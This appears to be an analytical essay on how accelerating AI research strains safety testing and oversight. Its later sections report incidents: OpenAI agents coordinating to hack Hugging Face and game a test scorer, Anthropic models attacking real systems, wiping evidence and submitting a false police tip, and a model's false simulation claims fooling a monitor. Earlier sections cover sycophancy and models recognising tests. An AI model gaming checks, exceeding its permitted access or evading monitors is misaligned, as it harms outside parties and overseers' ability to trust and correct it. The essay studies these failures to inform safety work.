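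Choosing good experiments is harder to automate than coding, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model could not score higher by being better at coding. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each of eight open-ended AI research tasks.

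Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Models' efficiency used to double every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled about every three. Their final scores, however, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Newer models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their best result is not improving any faster. The models worked on assigned research problems, so the experiment could not test whether they would have chosen good ones.

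### Is research as a whole going faster?

A company can produce far more code while its research barely speeds up, so the most important evidence comes from METR's direct look inside Anthropic. METR's investigators interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their main conclusions that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

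The case for lasting acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's internal models are included. From public models alone, one can still argue that there was only a single jump. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate reason, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking the reasoning behind a very important number.

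A small experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives similar evidence. METR gave people eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, of a kind that models are good at.

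The pilot compares two models, which avoids a problem with comparing AI to no AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that its earlier type of experiment had become unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results probably underestimated how much AI helps.

Kwa (2026), one of the METR researchers who introduced time horizons, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result still requires as much other work as before, even instant coding could at most double research output, and the amount of code along with it. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are replacing some of that other work with code, which is now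 easier to produce. Kwa concludes that, under standard economic models, each researcher's output has more than doubled.

That conclusion assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as the old code, which is doubtful. One reader suggested in a reply to Kwa that a company might now test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with him.

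Asking staff how much faster they work with AI is a poor way to measure the speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because few people responded and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it automates all of it.

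These estimates all have serious weaknesses, but the weaknesses differ, and most of the estimates are close to a factor of two. So a speed-up of about that size at the leading companies is more likely than not.

### How far the frontier moves during a safety study

Suppose a team needs three months to find out why a model cheats on its tasks and how to stop it. The faster AI capability grows, the further the finding will lag behind the most advanced models when it arrives. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, those models will be 1.8 times as capable by then (2^(3/3.6)). If it doubles every 1.8 months, they will be 3.2 times as capable (2^(3/1.8)).

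The 3.6 months is METR's doubling time for time horizons, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous or different. Some findings will also carry over to the next model. But although the team has the same three months and works just as carefully in both cases, its results in the second describe a model much further behind the newest one.

Using AI to speed up the safety work would fix the problem. If AI helped the team finish in six weeks, frontier models would be only 1.8 times as capable as when the team started, even with capability doubling every 1.8 months.

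### Whether safety research speeds up too

OpenAI says one reason to automate research is that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. Some safety work can already be automated. Models can write the code for an experiment, run a standard test on each new version, try thousands of inputs to find one that makes a model misbehave, or repeat published studies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can rerun the code behind a paper and confirm its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

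Anthropic has also reported that Claude completed an open-ended safety research project in April 2026, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without step-by-step instructions. This is progress, but one project is very little evidence about the whole field.

The harder part is deciding which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced safety researchers rate research proposals that Claude had written. After the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals with the clearest preferences. They estimate that a human researcher agrees with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, that is only just distinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give.

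Models also show poor judgement outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, although a proposal can be good even if nobody published it. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

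If models are bad at choosing questions in every field, capability research will probably suffer less than safety research, because capability researchers can make up for poor judgement with volume. They can let agents try a thousand mediocre ideas and keep whichever ones raise a test score. Safety researchers can do this when they have a trustworthy score, but for many of the most important problems they don't. Baig and colleagues point out that to detect deception, a researcher has to work out what a model believes and intends. An agent that tries a thousand ways to make a model look honest may find one that fools the test without making the model honest. Safety researchers also have to forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet.

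Automated safety research may also be hard to trust. If the models doing it are misaligned, their results may be wrong in ways that suit those models, and people have to check them at human speed. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's worry that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

Some things take time however good the AI is. Anthropic's examples, according to The Next Web, include learning what a drug does over decades of use and waiting until the constitution allows an election. In AI safety, nobody can learn in a week how operators' vigilance changes after a year of working with a reliable agent. Faster work at a laboratory also won't make courts and legislatures move at the same pace.

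None of these studies estimates how much AI speeds up safety research, so they offer no figure to compare with METR's estimate for capabilities. The evidence so far suggests that capability work is easier to automate, but most of it comes from tests of judgement rather than measurements of finished safety work. OpenAI itself writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. On the day it published those figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

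### Unreliable agents, scarce chips and slow experiments

Ramez Naam thinks that forecasts of runaway progress rely on misleading charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about agents doing real work, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. He also finds that the gap is growing.

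This is a strong objection to treating a time horizon of 27 hours as proof that a model could replace a researcher for three working days, but a weaker argument that the feedback loop has not begun. Naam acknowledges the criticism that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, no model would reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Researchers also give harder tasks to better agents, which holds the success rate down. And an agent that often fails can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to spot and it can try again.

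A more fundamental objection is that research needs chips as well as researchers. Researchers have to test new training methods in experiments, some of which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and a cleverer researcher can't make a training run finish early. Forethought's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but if labour and computing power contributed equally and the number of chips stayed fixed, doubling the labour would multiply effort by only 1.4. The ratio of λ to β would then have to be above 2, instead of 1, for growth to accelerate.

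Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes through this objection by dividing the loop into three stages:

- **Better models provide more research labour.** METR's findings made him much more confident of this, since a moderate rise in capability recently led to a large rise in useful labour.
- **More labour produces more research effort overall.** Progress has roughly doubled in speed although the growth of computing power has not accelerated. He thinks this rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck view, in which extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he always found more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, and those need more chips.
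- **More research effort produces better models.** Here he became only a little more confident.

Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". This seems right, and it is more cautious than what many readers concluded from the same report. Better experiments can get more out of the same chips, as Opus 5.5's did in *TasteVal*, but no one knows how much more. METR found no bottleneck, which is some evidence that there isn't one, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

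The safety argument doesn't depend on an explosion, however. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated after that, and he doubts that people could cope with even this. In the three-month study example, one doubling of speed raised the lag from 1.8 to 3.2. A shortage of chips would limit how bad the problem gets, and it is also why some proposals for slowing AI focus on computing power.

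### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that fast progress in AI research means fast change in society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because workers have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise, and hospitals and banks have good reasons to be careful. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly four decades, until their owners redesigned them around it. If AI follows the same pattern, society will have years to notice problems and fix them.

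This argument is persuasive for most of the economy. A model that could run a hospital's records won't do so the month it comes out. But the feedback loop only requires AI developers to use their own models, and they adopt them extremely quickly. In about eight months, OpenAI's researchers went from modest use of agents to more agent hours than human hours. Loss of control could also start inside an AI developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so caution at hospitals and banks could not have prevented the attack.

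Slow adoption can even make matters worse, because it also delays defences. A hospital that takes five years to adopt an AI records system may take as long to adopt AI tools that find flaws in its security, while attackers can use new tools without waiting for a committee's approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this concern by distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning what it can do to its surroundings. A highly capable model with no access to money, networks or machines can do little damage, and people decide how much access to give it. This is a good argument for strictly limiting what agents inside AI companies can access. But in July, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, and more capable agents will probably be better at gaining it.

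## What goes unexamined when testing is rushed

A developer that produces models faster can either test each one less or delay its release longer. Delays do more harm when rivals are close, so testing is an obvious place to save time. How much a company misses depends on which tests it cuts, and it would miss some faults even with plenty of time to test.

### From the end of training to release

Procedures differ between companies and the steps often overlap, but a new frontier model usually goes through something like this:

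1. Staff start using the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment.
2. Evaluators test its abilities, especially dangerous ones such as breaking into computers or helping to make weapons.
3. They test its behaviour, for example whether it lies, cheats or ignores instructions.
4. An outside organisation runs its own tests, usually by sending the model tasks over the internet.
5. The developer repairs faults by training the model further or adding filters.
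6. Evaluators repeat the tests, because a repair can disturb something that used to work.
7. The developer releases the model to the public.

Developers use the results of ability tests to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It was somewhat unsure of this, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

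Published dates give only a rough idea of how long the whole sequence takes. METR (2026) reached its findings on the next version, Mythos 5.2, on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. That left almost seven weeks for repairs and retesting, which does not look rushed. But METR had tested an early snapshot, so its findings don't cover any changes Anthropic made in those weeks. The two versions came out only about ten weeks apart, and METR finished assessing the second three weeks after the system card for the first came out.

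Some steps are easier to cut than others. Retesting comes last and repeats work that staff have already done. Outside testing is partly optional. In their policies, Anthropic promises evaluation by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible", as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Companies may not treat behaviour tests as grounds to stop a launch. In early 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

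Outside testers also have to take some things on trust. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results of its GPT-5 tests were not misleading. Testers who have less time to look for themselves have to rely more on such answers.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the Financial Times that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, rather than the usual several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). By comparison, GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change reckless.

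The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes the testing of OpenAI's o3 model. People involved said that testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. When a journalist later asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks.

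All of these accounts go back to one newspaper's anonymous sources. The drop from months to days may also exaggerate how much testing was lost, because software can now run tests overnight that once took people weeks. But automation helps less with the slower parts of the job, such as inventing a test for a new kind of fault or working out why a model did something odd. The testers' statement that their work had become less thorough is therefore more worrying than the shorter schedule.

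### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI traced the fault to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

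Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and decided to launch.

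The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behavioural problems block future releases, even when it can't measure them precisely.

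OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline, and another month of the same tests would probably have given the same good results. The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the fault because it judged the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had encouraged the flattery. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to follow up on the testers' doubts. The company could evidently have written a test for sycophancy, since it began adding one to its process after the rollback.

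Even if a rushed company runs every test on its list, it gives up the chance to stop and investigate unexpected results.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it. It can then no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one, just as an easy exam can't rank the best students in a class.

Early in 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on them that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a workday to more than a working week. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that there were few very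 long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing anyone.

The remedy is to build harder tests, but they are slow and expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Even 20 specialists working full-time would need four weeks, not counting the time needed to write the tasks.

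METR has since added much longer tasks that can measure public models again. But Kinniment and colleagues still say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Once models outperform the best human experts available, comparing them with those experts no longer shows how far ahead the models are. METR also uses open-ended tasks, but people have to judge many of the answers, which takes longer than an automatic check.

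Saturation matters for safety because developers use ability tests to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. If a model fails a hard test, it probably lacks the ability, provided it was trying. But a model that passes every test could have far more ability than the tests require, so evaluators have to rely on judgement. METR considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain. It based its assessment partly on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview.

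When AI development is rushed, models become too capable for existing tests sooner, and companies have less reason to wait for new tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities. When METR tested GPT-5, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating.

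Anthropic has published figures for several of its models. It runs them through simulated situations, and an automated investigator then examines the model's internal workings for signs that it took the situation for a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the results. They give the share of transcripts in which this recognition appeared to influence a real choice:

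| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Another AI model scores the transcripts, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement. They also don't measure what difference the awareness made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether Mythos 5.2 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

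That estimate is more important than the 43%. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a random 43% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.57%, which is too low but still reveals the fault. But the measured rate could be close to zero, however often the model misbehaves in real use, if the tests it recognises are mostly those that could elicit serious misbehaviour. This is plausible, since those tests are often the least realistic.

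Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by copying the files, tools and untidiness of a real office. They can also look inside the model for signs of test awareness, as Anthropic does, or suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. All of this takes longer than rerunning an old test. Test awareness would not make results misleading if a model behaved the same way whether or not it classified the situation as real. Anthropic asks Claude to behave this way, but developers still have to check that it does.

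### Rare faults and slow ones

Some faults are so rare that a normal amount of testing will probably miss them. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of triggering it. To have a 95% chance, evaluators would need about 300,000 conversations. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week with the released system, they would trigger the fault about 5,000 times a week.

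A company with enough chips can run 300,000 conversations quickly, so a short schedule need not prevent testing on that scale. But a person or an AI model still has to notice the fault in the records. OpenAI could have run its standard tests on millions of GPT-4o's answers without detecting the flattery, because none of those tests measured it. AI models can help read the records, but they aren't reliable enough yet. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, describing the AI tools that investigators used after the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable".

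Other faults take time to develop, and more chips won't necessarily reveal them sooner. An agent may behave well for a day but not after three weeks on the same project, when it has built up notes, passwords and contacts with other agents. A five-day test can't show that later behavior directly. Evaluators can simulate some of those three weeks by giving a model an invented history, but they have to guess what that history would contain.

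### At work before anyone outside has looked

Public release is late to finish testing a model, because it may already have been working inside the company for weeks. During prerelease testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By Anthropic's own figures, AI played at least a collaborating role in more than 90% of the company's research and development work in August.

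An internal model can also have access that no customer would get, such as access to the code that trains its successor. Apollo Research describes how a model that secretly pursued its own goals could use this kind of access to alter its training or hide copies of itself.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could take over much of AI research without outsiders knowing, because companies use new systems internally first. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Existing reporting rules either cover internal use poorly or don't specify what companies should report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but these are incomplete and hard to compare.

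The paper also argues that people could lose the ability to correct mistakes. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned model could also corrupt the development of the next one.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they decide to widen a model's internal use, where the model influences important research decisions, who oversees it, and what goes wrong. A more demanding option is to have independent evaluators test a model before the company deploys it internally. They also suggest that companies run certain tests on isolated networks so that a misbehaving model can't get out.

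The paper makes a good case that outsiders can't see enough, but it does not measure how often companies use untested models. Gioino reports that Chan went further at a September briefing, saying that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this was potentially a factor in recent incidents, but did not name any of them.

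The companies' own admissions are stronger evidence. According to Gioino, OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies during tests lacked the monitoring and filters that the public versions have.

Evaluators have a good reason to turn off some safeguards in a test. A filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack, which is what they want to know. But this reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can record what a model does without interfering. Turning off the filters makes it more important that the test environment is secure. In OpenAI's case, the monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, so a company can't assume that monitoring is enough.

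*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise points out that rules which take effect at public release do not address the risks of AI research inside companies. Requiring checks before internal use would fix this, but it would put a company at a large disadvantage to rivals without such a rule. If outside testers needed four weeks before staff could use a new model, a company releasing one every ten weeks would go without its best tool 40% of the time. It is also hard to say when internal deployment starts, since staff can use a model while they are still training it.

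A less demanding option is to test the safeguards around internal models, because these don't change completely with every new version. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues caution that this was a pilot with a narrow scope. Still, it is encouraging that one person could find so much in three weeks, but the result also suggests that Anthropic had been relying on a weaker system than it thought.

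### Does real use teach more than testing?

Some people would reply that a company learns more from releasing a model than from testing it for another month. OpenAI argues that real use helps it find subtle problems and understand what matters to users, and that its tests will sometimes lag behind. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full rollout, after its whole review process had missed it.

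Using models for real work can also show that test results are misleading. Naam found that the tasks models can reliably complete in companies' own research are much shorter than test scores suggest. Incidents during cybersecurity tests also made Anthropic less certain, so in September it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

A company learns from people's use of a model only about the things it measures. Real users tried the GPT-4o update before launch, and their favorable ratings were misleading. The larger release gave OpenAI better information, but it also exposed hundreds of millions of people to the fault. Expanding gradually from a small group would limit the harm, as long as the company measures more than whether people like the model.

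Learning from use works best when a fault is easy to see and reverse. Flattery was both, since users could read it in their own conversations and OpenAI could restore the old model in a day. If a coding agent hides its mistakes, users may not notice anything to report. If an agent leaks a company's secrets, restoring an older model won't get them back. Testing before release is most valuable for faults like these, even though tests often miss them.

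Public use also can't reveal a fault before internal deployment begins. By the time the first customers report a problem, the developer may already have spent weeks using the model to help build the next one.

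## How an unnoticed fault can become a loss of control

If testing misses a fault, people can still prevent a loss of control by noticing what the model is doing, realising that something is wrong and stopping it. Whether they do this in time depends partly on how fast the model acts and partly on how well they supervise it.

### Oversight as a control loop

Engineers in safety-critical industries have a method for studying how supervision fails, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The method treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. In a control loop, a controller (a person, team or program) observes the system, judges whether it is within those limits, corrects it if it isn't, and checks whether the correction worked. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such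 as deaths or stolen data, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what and look for ways each part of the loop could fail.

A search for broken parts can miss accidents in which every part does its job. Suppose an agent deletes only files it has permission to delete, a monitoring program reports only forbidden actions, and a reviewer reads every report. The company can still lose its customer records, because the agent may have permission to delete them, and the program would not report a permitted deletion to the reviewer.

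Barrett and colleagues analyzed only a simple arrangement of controller and system. They left groups of agents and self-improving AI for later work, although the same four steps apply to both.

Speed makes every step harder. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes an action every ten seconds, for a total of 360,000 an hour. Nobody can read all of those, so a program flags one action in 10,000 for a person to review. That still produces 36 alerts an hour, and if each takes 15 minutes to judge, the company needs nine people reviewing alerts at all times. While one of them considers an alert, the agents take another 90,000 actions. If the flagged agent passes a stolen password to the others in that time, blocking that agent no longer solves the problem.

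Checking whether a repair worked takes time, however many people the company hires. If a fault causes trouble about once every ten days, there is an 82% chance that the first two days after a failed repair will pass without trouble. Staff would have to wait about 30 days for the chance of seeing no trouble to fall to 5%. A company that releases a new model every ten weeks will be tempted to lift its restrictions before then.

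### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's supervision failed at every step of this loop. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

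OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a test named ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through one particular security flaw and retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI told the agents that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI intended them to have no contact with one another.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

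On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a message where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most of those using the board at the time joined anyway. A few refused, and one hesitated because it had no authorisation but carried on when another agent posted "GO".

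Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Most already had the secret text, obtained by a shortcut, but they had read the test's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they had got the text. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but neither account describes any aim beyond passing the test and helping other agents pass.

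The message board was not new in July. Agents had left the first such note on 12 May, during a training run, and OpenAI had several chances to understand what was happening:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp its significance |
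| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a message board | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared internal system | OpenAI took the system offline, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

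Someone at OpenAI noticed after two weeks, but the company took almost eight more weeks to understand what it had seen. In one respect, this is worse than Mowshowitz's version, in which nobody at OpenAI noticed for months. Hugging Face had by then detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

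For many training runs and most internal coding work, OpenAI used monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate with hindsight. The 27 June alert is more troubling because the tool worked and responders found the right cause but judged it harmless.

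The July repair closed particular gaps in the software but did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when a message board existed, and the model's agents built a new one the day after testing resumed. Waiting longer would not have revealed this problem, because the agents involved were not running. OpenAI needed to restart a few of them first and watch them closely.

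OpenAI has since changed each part of its supervision. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which reverses the burden of proof that applied in June. The company is also training its models to stop and report when a task is impossible. It paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

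The independent investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, could redact the report, and did not let the investigators run the main model. By agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their explanation of the agents' motives.

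This was a deviation on the Apollo scale. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But the harm was hard to interrupt, which the scale is also meant to measure. OpenAI's first repair failed, and by 19 July agents had gained full control of one of its own research clusters. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but for weeks it did not know it needed to.

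### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found four cases in its own records in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions.

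One of these cases dates from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records but missed the relevant ones. It then searched 481 million, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read. At one minute per record, a person would need about 77 working years to read those.

Companies therefore have to use AI to watch AI, but a monitor can accept faulty reasoning from the model it watches. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. One of Anthropic's new monitors, tested on the case afterwards, accepted this reasoning and would have missed the attack. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that the models had attacked real targets because the models believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it was trying to disclose the incidents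 quickly and should not have made such a strong claim from the model's statements alone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Fortune (2026) reported that agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped evidence of their actions. Wiping evidence is more worrying than the attacks because it damages the first step of the control loop.

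Milder faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal effect.

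In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, make purchases or enter personal data, but not to submit forms. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found it marked as spam and called the delay "unacceptable".

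All of these cases are deviations, and the police tip is a very small one. But Hugging Face noticed within days that someone was attacking it, whereas the police had no reason to suspect anything. When a fault does little harm, people outside the company are unlikely to report it, so the company has to find it on its own.

Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also switched off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring works.

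### What makes a fault hard to undo

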